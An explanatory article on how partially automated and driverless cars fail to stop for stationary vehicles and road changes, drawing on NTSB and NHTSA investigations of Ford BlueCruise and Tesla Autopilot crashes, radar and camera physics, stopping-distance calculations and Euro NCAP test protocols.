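# How self-driving systems fail at road ends, stopped vehicles and sudden changes in road conditions

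## How a self-driving system decides where to drive and when to stop

A self-driving system uses sensors, software and controls to steer a road vehicle and set its speed. Some systems assist a human driver, who has to keep watching the road, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds handle ordinary traffic well but fail repeatedly in three situations. In the first, the road ends, splits or closes for construction, and the car keeps following a route that is no longer there. In the second, a vehicle is stopped in the lane, and the car brakes late, doesn't brake at all, or stops behind it and stays there. In the third, rain, floodwater, glare or ice changes the driving conditions within seconds, and the car keeps driving as before.

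### Who has to act

Engineers and regulators classify these systems by how they divide the work between person and machine. They usually use SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an industry standard with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on every road). The 2021 edition also defines the levels by the roles of the user and the system, not by how well the system drives. Most recorded failures involve Level 2 or Level 4.

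Partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Ford's BlueCruise is typical. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes it as combining adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with a function that keeps the car centred in its lane. On some highways the driver may let go of the wheel, and a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also Level 2 despite its name. Version 15 began to reach customers in November 2026, and according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) the driver must still watch the road at all times.

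A driverless system (Level 4) does all the driving within set limits and does not rely on a human to take over. Alphabet's Waymo had extended its taxi service to 14 US cities by September 2026, and Amazon's Zoox had begun charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox, Alphabet's Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*. Tesla's Robotaxi service covered parts of six metropolitan areas in October. Every Tesla Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area carries a safety driver, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, so the service there is not driverless.

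Tesla's two products show why the automation levels are about the roles of driver and system. Version 15 of the supervised system shares its vision software with the Robotaxi. If that software misses a stopped lorry while running in a customer's car, the driver is supposed to notice and brake without waiting for a warning. SAE International doesn't count such lapses as system failures when they are brief and come from the design limits of a Level 2 system. It treats covering for them as part of the driver's job. In a driverless car, nobody on board has that job. When the system can't continue, it has to bring the car to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, by itself. The car might stop on the hard shoulder or in the lane it is already in. A person in a remote centre can sometimes advise a robotaxi that can't interpret a situation, but only if the system has detected the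 problem.

(Level 3 lies in between: the person may look away but must take over on request. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists it as not widely available, and tells buyers that every car on sale needs the driver's full attention.)

### The conditions a system is built for

Each system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. One example in SAE International's standard is a system for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works up to 80 mph on what Ford calls Blue Zone roads. These are highways that have entrance and exit ramps, a detailed map, and lanes and curves within certain limits. Tesla's robotaxis stay within mapped-out zones and mostly avoid highways.

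Regulators can shrink the domain in which a self-driving system may operate. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The taxis continued to serve ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

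A car can easily tell from a satellite fix whether it is inside a service area or on a Blue Zone road. Other limits of its domain appear without notice, such as a row of cones, a sheet of water or fog over a bridge. The car then has to recognise from its own sensors that it has left its domain, possibly in the conditions those sensors handle worst. The conditions that switch a system off may also match its domain only loosely. The NTSB found that a lane closure or a narrowed lane will usually switch off hands-free driving in BlueCruise, but the presence of a work zone alone does not.

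### From sensor to brake

Between an obstacle and the brakes lies a chain of steps, and it starts with what the sensors can physically measure.

A camera records brightness and colour, which the system uses to read signs, see lane lines and tell brake lights from reflectors. Software has to infer distance from the image, and the quality of the image depends on the light. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark and in fog, but it gives only a coarse outline and is especially poor at distinguishing a stationary vehicle from a bridge or a sign. Lidar times the reflections of many thousands of laser pulses a second to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It supplies its own light, so it works at night, but heavy rain, spray and snow scatter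 the beam.

Companies combine sensors in different ways. The Ford Mustang Mach-E in the NTSB's investigation had one forward camera and five radars. Waymo uses lidar, radar, cameras and microphones, and its public affairs manager called lidar "the most important piece of the puzzle", according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Zoox also uses lidar. Tesla relies on cameras and, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, has no lidar.

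A real crash illustrates the rest of the chain. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at about 71 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, with BlueCruise engaged and hands-free. A Hyundai Elantra stood in its lane behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the Ford's driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. One of the Ford's modules had stored the last two seconds of what the software registered.

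Software first has to detect an object in the sensor data and classify it. It does this with the help of sensor fusion, which combines camera and radar readings into one estimate of what is around the car. The Ford's fusion software detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 15 metres away. The camera system never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection came from radar.

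*Tracking.* One reading is a snapshot. The software links successive readings into a single object with a position and a speed, and this takes time. Two seconds before impact the Ford's log held a different vehicle, moving, 71 metres ahead and nearly 5 metres to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved round the stopped cars. The Elantra itself was about 64 metres away at that moment, and the log contains no trace of it. (The module stores only the vehicle that the software treats as the one ahead in its lane, so the log is a narrow window.)

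*Prediction.* Next, the software estimates where each object will be over the coming seconds. This is simple for a wreck on a motorway once the software has recognised it as stationary. It is harder for a van at a city kerb, which may be parked, unloading or waiting for a light.

In the planning step, the system picks a path and a speed. In a car like the Ford, two functions can slow it down. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) brakes smoothly and early. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when a collision is imminent, and it requires more certainty because braking hard for no reason is itself dangerous. In Philadelphia, the software's confidence that the Elantra was a threat was too low, so it did not request emergency braking. It did request a warning to the driver 0.2 seconds before the crash.

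*Braking.* Only now does the car slow down. The Ford never got this far.

### Separate modules, single networks and stored maps

That sequence describes a modular system, in which separate pieces of software each pass their results to the next, first a list of objects, then tracks, then predicted paths. Engineers can inspect what passes between the pieces, which is how the NTSB could tell a late detection from a rejected brake request. But each piece passes on only what its designers provided for. If the object list has no entry for "road that stops here", the planner won't receive that information.

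The alternative is a single large neural network trained end to end, mostly on recorded human driving, to drive from camera images. It can pick up cues that no engineer wrote down, but its decisions are harder to explain and its behaviour in scenes unlike its training data is hard to predict. Tesla describes version 15 of FSD as an end-to-end network, but the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) limit learned navigation to the start and end of a trip for now. This suggests that FSD combines the two designs, with something more conventional still choosing the route in between.

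Systems also differ in how much they know about a road before they reach it. Some use a prior map, a stored, detailed map of lanes, signs and signals that the system compares with what it senses. Zoox sends test vehicles to map a new city manually before its robotaxis arrive. Ford's BlueCruise uses a third party's map that includes road geometry, traffic signs and large structures such as overpasses. A prior map gives the system information about the road beyond the range of its sensors, and it can help the system identify a strange radar echo as a bridge. But the map becomes outdated when a crew closes a lane. The software then needs a rule for whether to use the map or the sensors, and the rule can differ by type of information. For example, BlueCruise uses the camera's reading when the map and camera disagree about a speed limit. Tesla's customer cars work largely without a detailed prior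 map and have to detect the lane layout as they drive. This avoids the problem of outdated maps but gives the cars less advance information about the road ahead.

### How much road a stop takes

All of this has to happen while there is still room to stop. Let v be the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, and a the rate at which the car then slows. During the delay the car covers v·t. After that its speed falls steadily from v to zero, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking covers v²/(2a). Together:

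d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, a gentle stop at 3.5 m/s² takes about 140 metres of braking. A hard stop at 8 m/s², near the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, takes about 61 metres. A half-second delay before braking adds about 16 metres to either. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so even a modest reduction in speed shortens it considerably. A wet or icy surface that halves the available braking doubles the distance.

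Engineers often express the same margin as time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. If your car is doing 70 mph, the closing speed is 20 mph when the car ahead is doing 50 and 70 mph when it has stopped. The last column below gives the time to collision at which the system must commit to braking to stop just short of a stationary object, again with a half-second delay.

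| Speed | Braking | Total stopping distance | Latest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mph | gentle (3.5 m/s²) | 156 m | 5.0 s |
| 70 mph | hard (8 m/s²) | 77 m | 2.5 s |
| 45 mph | gentle (3.5 m/s²) | 68 m | 3.4 s |
| 45 mph | hard (8 m/s²) | 35 m | 1.8 s |

By these figures, the Philadelphia crash looks nearly unavoidable even before the software registered anything. The NTSB calculated that the Elantra was visible around the curve from at least 160 metres, unless traffic blocked the view. That was just enough distance for a gentle stop at the Ford's speed, and more than twice what was needed at the posted 45 mph. By the start of the log, with 64 metres left, even hard braking would not have prevented the crash, though it would have removed most of the car's speed before impact. Immediate full braking from the moment of detection, 0.4 seconds before impact, would still have left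 the car going at over 60 mph.

The table also shows how early the sensors must identify a stopped vehicle. To stop smoothly from 70 mph, the system has to be sure at 156 metres that the object is a vehicle, that it is in the lane and that it isn't moving. At that distance an ordinary car spans about two-thirds of a degree of the camera's view, which gives the system little evidence. If it waits for better evidence, it has less road left in which to stop.

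### What the evidence can show

Researchers learn about these failures from several kinds of record. Track tests repeat a staged scene under known conditions, which allows fair comparisons between cars, but they cover only the scenes somebody thought to stage. Road tests include unplanned situations but can rarely repeat them. Some organisations use both. For *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), the insurers' safety institute IIHS used a closed track where it could and put a second employee in the passenger seat on public roads. Crash investigations examine causes in the most depth, but because they start from a crash, they can't show how often the same system stopped in time. A recall identifies a fault serious enough that the maker has to fix it, but doesn't give a failure rate. Waymo, for example, recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June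 2026 over missed ramp closures and construction zones. Disengagement reports count how often test cars went back to manual control, and the totals depend heavily on what each company chooses to count.

Crash totals need the most care when they are used to compare supervised cars with driverless ones. Companies that report under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* do not have to state how many miles their vehicles drove. Driverless fleets generally record their crashes in detail, whereas the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

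## Stopped vehicles on fast roads: why the car may not brake

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) copes well with a queue that forms ahead, because it is already following a moving car and slows when that car does. It has much more difficulty with a vehicle that had stopped before coming into range, and at motorway speed many systems brake for it late or not at all. This is partly due to the physical limits of radar and partly due to carmakers' decisions about how much unnecessary braking to accept.

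### Why radar struggles with a stationary car

Radar measures closing speed from the shift in an echo's frequency. If your car is doing 70 mph and the one ahead is doing 50, that car's echo differs in frequency from the echoes of stationary objects, so software can pick it out even if the antenna gives only a rough direction. Once the car ahead has stopped, its echo has the same shift as those from the guard rail, the sign gantry and the next bridge.

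(Strictly, the shifts differ a little, because radar measures only the part of the motion that lies along the line to the object. For a gantry 150 metres ahead and 5 metres up, the difference at 70 mph is less than 0.02 metres per second. A radar that collects echoes for 20 milliseconds can separate speeds only if they are about 0.1 metres per second apart.)

That leaves direction. Angular resolution is the smallest angle at which a radar can separate two objects at the same distance, and it is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Most car radars work at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 mm. For an antenna 10 cm wide:

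0.0039 m / 0.10 m = 0.039 radians, or about 2.2°

0.039 × 150 m = 5.8 m

An American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, and the radar's 2.2° beam is wider than that at distances beyond about 94 metres. At 150 metres, a stopped car and a barrier or signpost beside it can therefore merge into a single echo. The radar can place a lone object more precisely, but objects at the roadside are rarely alone. At 70 mph, 94 metres is far too short for a gentle stop, and the car would have to start braking hard within about half a second.

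Radar also has trouble telling objects apart by height. An overpass 5 metres up and 150 metres away is only 1.9° above the road, and many car radars have even coarser resolution vertically than horizontally. The radar measures distance well enough to separate a car from a bridge 40 metres behind it, but it can't easily tell which of the two is the car.

Software can partly get around this problem by recording whether an object has moved. According to the NTSB, Ford's adaptive cruise control treats a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never interpreted it as moving. The system therefore still recognises a car that it has followed to a standstill, which is why it can handle queues. A car that has already broken down in an otherwise empty lane can be treated as stationary, because the sensors have never detected it moving.

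### Missed cars and false braking

Carmakers don't have cars brake for every strong stationary radar echo roughly ahead, because signs, bridges and similar structures produce such echoes too. Even software that rarely mistook these structures for stopped cars would cause many false brakings. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a driver covers 10,000 motorway miles a year and passes ten structures per mile, or 100,000 a year. If the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a stopped car, the car brakes falsely ten times a year. If the driver meets a real stopped car in a fast lane once in five years, there are 50 false alarms for each real one.

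False braking at 70 mph is dangerous because another vehicle may be following closely. Drivers who experience it often may also switch the function off. Engineers therefore require more evidence before the car brakes, but by the time the car has that evidence, it is usually closer to the stopped vehicle. At 70 mph, it travels about 3 metres for every tenth of a second it waits.

ACC has to act first, at long range, where the evidence is weakest. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can wait until the object is closer, but it needs more certainty. The Mach-E's software rated its fused radar and camera detections from 0 to 5 and required a 5 for emergency braking. The forward collision warning had no such threshold, because a false warning does little harm.

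The NTSB notes that radar often detects bridges and other fixed structures, so manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar has detected. In those cars, the camera has to confirm the radar's detection. If it can't, the car may continue towards the object at full speed.

### Where cameras fail

A camera can distinguish a car from a bridge by its shape, which the radar can't do. The software learns those shapes from a very large number of labelled images, and it is most reliable on vehicles that resemble the ones in them. Most vehicles that a car approaches from behind on a motorway are upright, square to the lane and showing tail lights. A fire engine parked diagonally across two lanes has a different outline, as does an overturned lorry or a flatbed carrying a wreck. Darkness hides much of the outline. Low-beam headlamps don't usefully light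 a dark object at 150 metres, and Ford warns in its owner's manual that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night.

After recognising a car ahead, the system must also establish that it isn't moving. A camera doesn't measure speed directly, so the system has to judge it from how quickly the car grows in the image, and at long range that growth is very slow. For a camera with 40 pixels per degree, a car 1.8 metres wide covers about 27 pixels at 150 metres. If you are doing 70 mph, its image widens in a tenth of a second by about 0.6 of a pixel if it has stopped, and about 0.2 if it is driving at 50 mph. Software can tell these apart by comparing more frames, but your car travels another 16 metres during half a second of frames.

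Human drivers also rely on seeing the vehicle ahead appear to grow larger. The NTSB considers this the main sign, on a lit but nearly empty road, that the vehicle is stopped.

Flashing emergency lights can make a vehicle harder for software to detect. *PaniCar* (Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested four widely used object detectors on vehicles with their emergency lights on. The detectors' confidence scores rose and fell with the flashes, at times dropping below the threshold for a detection. These dropouts could considerably delay a system that needs several good frames in a row to start tracking a vehicle. The experiment shows a plausible mechanism for crashes, but not that it caused any particular one.

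### What other sensors change

Higher-resolution radar addresses the cause of the problem. Engineers combine many transmitters and receivers so that they act as one larger antenna. Twelve transmitters and sixteen receivers give 192 combinations, which at the usual half-wavelength spacing are equivalent to an antenna about 37 cm wide. This improves the resolution to about 0.6°, or 1.6 metres at a distance of 150 metres, which is less than the width of a car. In practice, designers use some of the combinations to measure height and separate overpasses from traffic, so the horizontal gain is smaller. Reflections off barriers and the road surface can still produce echoes in places where there is no object.

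Lidar measures shape and distance together. With laser pulses 0.1° apart, neighbouring points at 150 metres are 26 cm apart, so the back of a car returns perhaps 35 points. That is enough to show an object of roughly the right size on the road surface, and matching it to a known vehicle matters much less. Dark, poorly reflecting surfaces at long range remain a weak point. Driverless services have a stronger reason to pay for lidar than makers of Level 2 (partially automated) cars, which can rely on the driver to respond to a stopped vehicle, at least on paper. If a driverless car were programmed to ignore stationary objects above some speed, there would be no driver to respond to them.

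A camera-only design avoids conflicts between radar and camera, as well as the radar's false echoes from bridges, but it loses the one sensor that measures closing speed directly and works in the dark. It also does not eliminate false braking. Tesla began to drop radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints in nine months that 2021 and 2022 model-year versions of those cars had braked for no reason on the highway.

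### Ford's speed threshold

Ford's adaptive cruise control does not respond to reported stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Ford designed it this way because of the risk of false detections at long distances. The NTSB puts the limit at 65 mph. The two crashes that drew attention to the rule happened at over 70 mph, above both limits.

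BlueCruise uses this ACC to brake in both its hands-free mode and its hands-on mode, which works up to 113 mph. A driver can therefore have both hands off the wheel at 75 mph in a car that, by design, will not slow smoothly for a vehicle already stopped in its lane. Ford's owner's manual gives general warnings, such as that ACC is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the threshold.

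Ford in effect switched off the early response above the threshold, but AEB, the late response, is still available there. According to the manual, AEB operates up to the car's top speed for both moving and stationary vehicles. However, Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to detect a stationary target with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes, which combined darkness with high speed.

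This approach is defensible because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road anyway, and sudden braking on a busy motorway endangers people who never chose to use the system. Ford also says its balance between missed and false detections is in line with the industry's. But drivers can't cover for a limitation nobody has told them about, especially when the same car brakes for stopped traffic every day at lower speeds. There may also have been options between sudden braking and doing nothing. A car that slowed at 1 m/s² for two seconds while its sensors collected more data would lose only about 4.5 mph if the radar echo turned out to come from a bridge.

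### Philadelphia: the last 160 metres

In Philadelphia, a Ford Mach-E struck a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95. The crash shows how little time a car has to stop when it responds late. The table compares the Elantra's position with what the Mach-E's log recorded. The last column gives the steady deceleration that would have stopped the Mach-E just short of the Elantra if the brakes had acted instantly, calculated as the speed squared divided by twice the distance.

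| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Recorded vehicle ahead | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 s | 160 m (524 ft) | none: the log had not begun | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 64 m (208.9 ft) | a moving car, 71 m ahead | 7.9 m/s² |
| 1.6 s | 51 m | none | 9.9 m/s² |
| 0.6 s | 19 m | none | 27 m/s² |
| 0.4 s | 15 m | a stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 | 34 m/s² |

At 2.0 seconds, the necessary braking is close to the limit for ordinary tyres, and a half-second delay before the brakes take effect would raise it to 10.6 m/s², beyond that limit. By the time the software reported a stationary vehicle, stopping would have required a deceleration of more than three times the acceleration due to gravity. The warning the system requested in the last 0.2 seconds could not have helped, and the NTSB couldn't establish whether the driver ever received it.

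At 2.0 seconds before impact with the Elantra, the software calculated a time to collision of 7.3 seconds with a moving car, probably the swerving Hyundai Genesis. The Genesis was doing 48 or 49 mph, so that reading did not indicate an emergency. The Genesis then dropped out of the record, and the next six readings, from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, contain no vehicle.

Engineers call it a cut-out when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stopped one. Cut-outs are hard for both people and software because the hazard appears at short range and they have not been tracking it. The Philadelphia crash may have been a cut-out, but the log covers only two seconds and the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis had changed lanes. If it moved over early, the Ford had a clear view for much longer.

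It is also impossible to tell from the log which sensor failed, or how. The stored camera image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres away with what looks like a person beside it. The camera's self-checks reported no blockage, so the camera had captured the scene but the software had failed to detect what was there. The radar's role is less certain. Because the log records so little, an empty radar entry could mean either that no echo arrived or that the software discarded one as roadside clutter.

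The layout of the road may explain this. Interstate 95 bends to the right there, and before the roadworks tightened the bend, its radius was about 1,750 metres. On a curve of that radius, a car's own lane 150 metres ahead is more than 6 metres to the right of where the car is pointing. For a car in the left lane, the central barrier is straight ahead at about 100 metres. In Philadelphia, this barrier was made of steel. It stood about 1.4 metres from the edge of the lane, and the Elantra had stopped close to that edge. At 64 metres, the 10 cm radar in the example above can't separate objects less than 2.5 metres apart. The NTSB did not examine this geometry, so it is only one of several possible explanations.

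Better sensors, however, would not have made the Ford's ACC brake. At 71 mph, the rule on stationary objects would have applied even if the sensors had detected the stopped vehicle perfectly at 160 metres.

At the posted 45 mph, a stop from 64 metres needs only 3.2 m/s², and ACC is free to respond. The NTSB concluded that at that speed the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash. Ford's Intelligent ACC could have kept the car closer to that speed. It adjusts the cruising speed to the limit, which it reads from signs and a stored map. The map had an out-of-date limit of 55 mph for this stretch and did not show the roadworks. This probably didn't matter on the night, since the camera's reading takes priority and there were four sets of 45 mph signs on the approach. The NTSB inferred from the car's speed that Intelligent ACC was switched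 off.

Switching it on might not have been enough, because drivers can set it to cruise up to 20 mph over the limit. Even with the signs read correctly, it could have allowed 65 mph, above the 62 mph threshold that NHTSA reports. With the map's figure, it could have allowed 75 mph, faster than the Ford was going.

### San Antonio: a straight road and no record

Eight days before the Philadelphia crash, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The Ford was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died.

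This crash lacked most of the complications of the Philadelphia one. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in the Ford's line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Stopping in that distance requires braking at only 1.4 m/s². At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda, but its driver estimated the gap at 5 to 15 seconds, and the NTSB ruled out a cut-out, in which a car ahead changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stopped vehicle. An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to respond, but the Ford's driver was mostly looking at the navigation screen.

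The San Antonio crash is therefore the clearer evidence that the system can miss an unobstructed stationary car. The NTSB listed the failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause there, whereas the contributing causes it listed for Philadelphia concern speed. The module that should have stored the sensor readings and camera images in San Antonio recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power in the impact. Data from other modules show that AEB was switched on and that the car never requested it. It is unknown whether the radar detected the Honda.

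Even late braking would have made serious injury less likely. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. The system must also activate at speeds up to 90 mph, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow the car above 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet away, as a car that just meets the 62 mph requirement would. The agency cites crash research that puts the probability of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% for one at 39 mph.

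### The federal investigation of BlueCruise

NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 because of these two crashes, and in January 2025 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from the 2021 to 2024 model years. By the time of the upgrade, the agency had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash. Those totals cover all the Ford and Lincoln vehicles with partial automation that NHTSA asked about, not just Mach-Es. There are around 2.5 million of these vehicles, and most have only the hands-on system.

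NHTSA lists six frontal crashes at the core of the case. Four involved Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, including the two fatal crashes, which killed three people. The other two involved other Fords with the hands-on system. The agency also identified a trend in the reports without a crash. Owners expected adaptive cruise control to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, but it didn't, and they had to brake hard themselves or automatic emergency braking stepped in. These are owners' allegations, and nobody has published the mileage needed to calculate a rate, but they suggest that drivers regularly encounter the limitation without having known about it.

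In June 2025 NHTSA asked Ford to give its engineering reasons for the speed threshold and disclose the alternatives it had considered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) also covers how detection changes with street lighting, lit tail lights, flashing hazard lights and the angle of the stopped vehicle. The public record contains no measurements of these effects for BlueCruise. Ford replied that August and later amended some of its answers.

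Ford says the system is safe when drivers pay attention. In The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford said that about three dozen of the roughly 2,000 reports involved crashes, nine of them with the hands-free BlueCruise system, and that customers had driven more than half a billion miles with BlueCruise. After the NTSB published its findings, Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers and said it would seriously consider the recommendations, CBT News reported. NHTSA's investigation was still open in February 2026, and it does not appear to have led to a recall since.

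### Tesla Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles

Tesla's older Level 2 system, Autopilot, combines cruise control with automatic steering, and it had the same kind of crash years earlier. On 22 January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot was following another car on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire engine stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its lights flashing. The car in front moved over to avoid it. The Tesla, which no longer had a car to follow, accelerated towards its set speed and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The collision warning came half a second before impact. Cut-out crashes like this one can therefore happen at city speeds too.

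By August 2021, NHTSA had counted 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or cruise control crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. Most happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares or cones. The agency opened an investigation, and by June 2022 it had counted 16 crashes with emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Automatic emergency braking had intervened in about half. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

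If a driver could see the fire engine for eight seconds and did nothing, a regulator can treat the crash as the car's failure to detect the vehicle or its failure to keep the driver's attention. NHTSA concentrated on the driver's attention. It met Tesla repeatedly from October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and on 12 December Tesla recalled every car in the US with Autopilot, more than 2 million in total. Tesla told NHTSA that Autopilot's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to keep drivers from misusing it. Its remedy was a software update that added warnings and alerts. Tesla accepted the recall but not NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring, Electrek (2024) reported.

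NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), it had by then expanded well beyond emergency vehicles to cover 956 crashes, and the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reported that at least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

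On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Tesla had reported 20 crashes in updated cars since December, according to the Associated Press (2024). That count alone is weak evidence that the recall failed, because more than 2 million cars had been eligible for the update and nobody expected crashes to stop. NHTSA's objections to the remedy itself are stronger evidence. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, as ABC 17 News's *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported. In its own tests, NHTSA also found no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The agency had covered the cabin camera for that comparison, so the result doesn't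 extend to cars whose camera has a clear view of the driver.

Tesla had installed the recall update in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion on whether the update reduced crashes. The defect Tesla declared concerned drivers' attention, and the recall did not require Tesla to improve how Autopilot detects a stopped fire engine.

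## Consumer and official track tests with stopped vehicles

Motoring clubs, insurers, regulators and a Chinese car website have driven cars at dummy vehicles to test whether the cars brake in time. These cars had partial automation (Level 2) or only emergency braking, so the results don't carry over to robotaxis.

### How a test works

Testers use a soft dummy car because some of the cars being tested will hit it. The American motoring club AAA uses a foam car that resembles a small hatchback. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, uses a target that follows an international standard, so different laboratories can compare results.

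Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) sets out the procedure for testing adaptive cruise control (ACC). The test driver sets ACC to the test speed and the shortest following distance, and uses the car's steering assistance if it has any. The car then approaches the stationary dummy at speeds from 60 km/h to 130 km/h (81 mph), in steps of 10 km/h. The laboratory runs the test with the dummy on a straight road and in a bend.

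A car earns one point for each speed at which ACC avoids the collision. It earns half a point if ACC slows the car by more than 15 km/h before automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates, and no points otherwise. Only braking of up to 5 m/s² counts as ACC. To stop within that limit, a car must start braking at least 130 metres away at 130 km/h, compared with 28 metres at 60 km/h.

A separate score, Safety Backup, allows AEB to help. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives a car half a point for reducing the impact speed by more than 30 km/h, and another quarter of a point for warning the driver more than 1.5 seconds before impact. A car that approaches at 130 km/h and hits the dummy at 99 km/h can therefore still earn three-quarters of a point if it gives that warning.

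The manufacturer first predicts the result at each speed, so the laboratory doesn't have to test them all. It tests the highest speed at which the car should stop, the highest at which it should only slow down, and one speed chosen at random. If a result doesn't match the prediction, the laboratory tests the neighbouring speeds until the results match.

Euro NCAP also covers the car's sensors one at a time to see whether the assistance switches off. If the manufacturer has declared that losing a sensor does not affect braking, the laboratory leaves that sensor covered and repeats the approach to the stopped dummy at the highest speed at which the car previously avoided hitting it.

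### Plain approaches, cut-ins and cut-outs

In a plain approach, the dummy stands in an open lane, in clear view of the sensors. In a cut-in, a slower car merges just ahead of the test car. In a cut-out, a lead vehicle swerves away, revealing the dummy. The table gives Euro NCAP's current set-ups.

| Test | Test car's speed | Other vehicle | Time to collision, ACC test | Time to collision, Safety Backup |
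|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain approach | 60–130 km/h | stopped | clear view throughout | the same |
| Cut-in | 50 km/h | merges at 10 km/h | 0 s | −1.5 s |
| Cut-in | 120 km/h | merges at 70 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Cut-out | 70 km/h | lead vehicle at 50 km/h, then a stopped car | 3 s | 2 s |
| Cut-out | 90 km/h | lead vehicle at 70 km/h, then a stopped car | 3 s | 2 s |

For a cut-in, the time is measured from the moment the other car finishes merging. Zero means that a test car that kept its speed would be touching the other car by then, and a negative time means the collision would have happened earlier. The test car therefore has to react while the other car is still crossing the lane line. That is demanding, but the merging car is moving and comes from a lane the sensors can usually see, so the software can start tracking it early.

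A cut-out is harder because the software can't track the dummy in advance. In Euro NCAP's test, the lead vehicle is large and its driver doesn't signal. The time in the table is the lead vehicle's own time to collision with the dummy when the lane change starts.

In the faster version, the lead vehicle travels at 70 km/h and starts to move over 58 metres before the dummy. If the test car is following one second behind and the lead vehicle is 5 metres long, the test car is then about 83 metres from the dummy. When the lead vehicle is halfway out of the lane, 1.5 seconds later, the test car has 53 metres left. With a half-second delay before the brakes act, it needs to slow at 4.4 m/s² to stop in time, just inside the limit for ACC. If the lead vehicle instead starts to move over 2 seconds before it would reach the dummy, and swerves more sharply, the test car has about 44 metres left and needs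 to slow at 5.5 m/s², which requires AEB.

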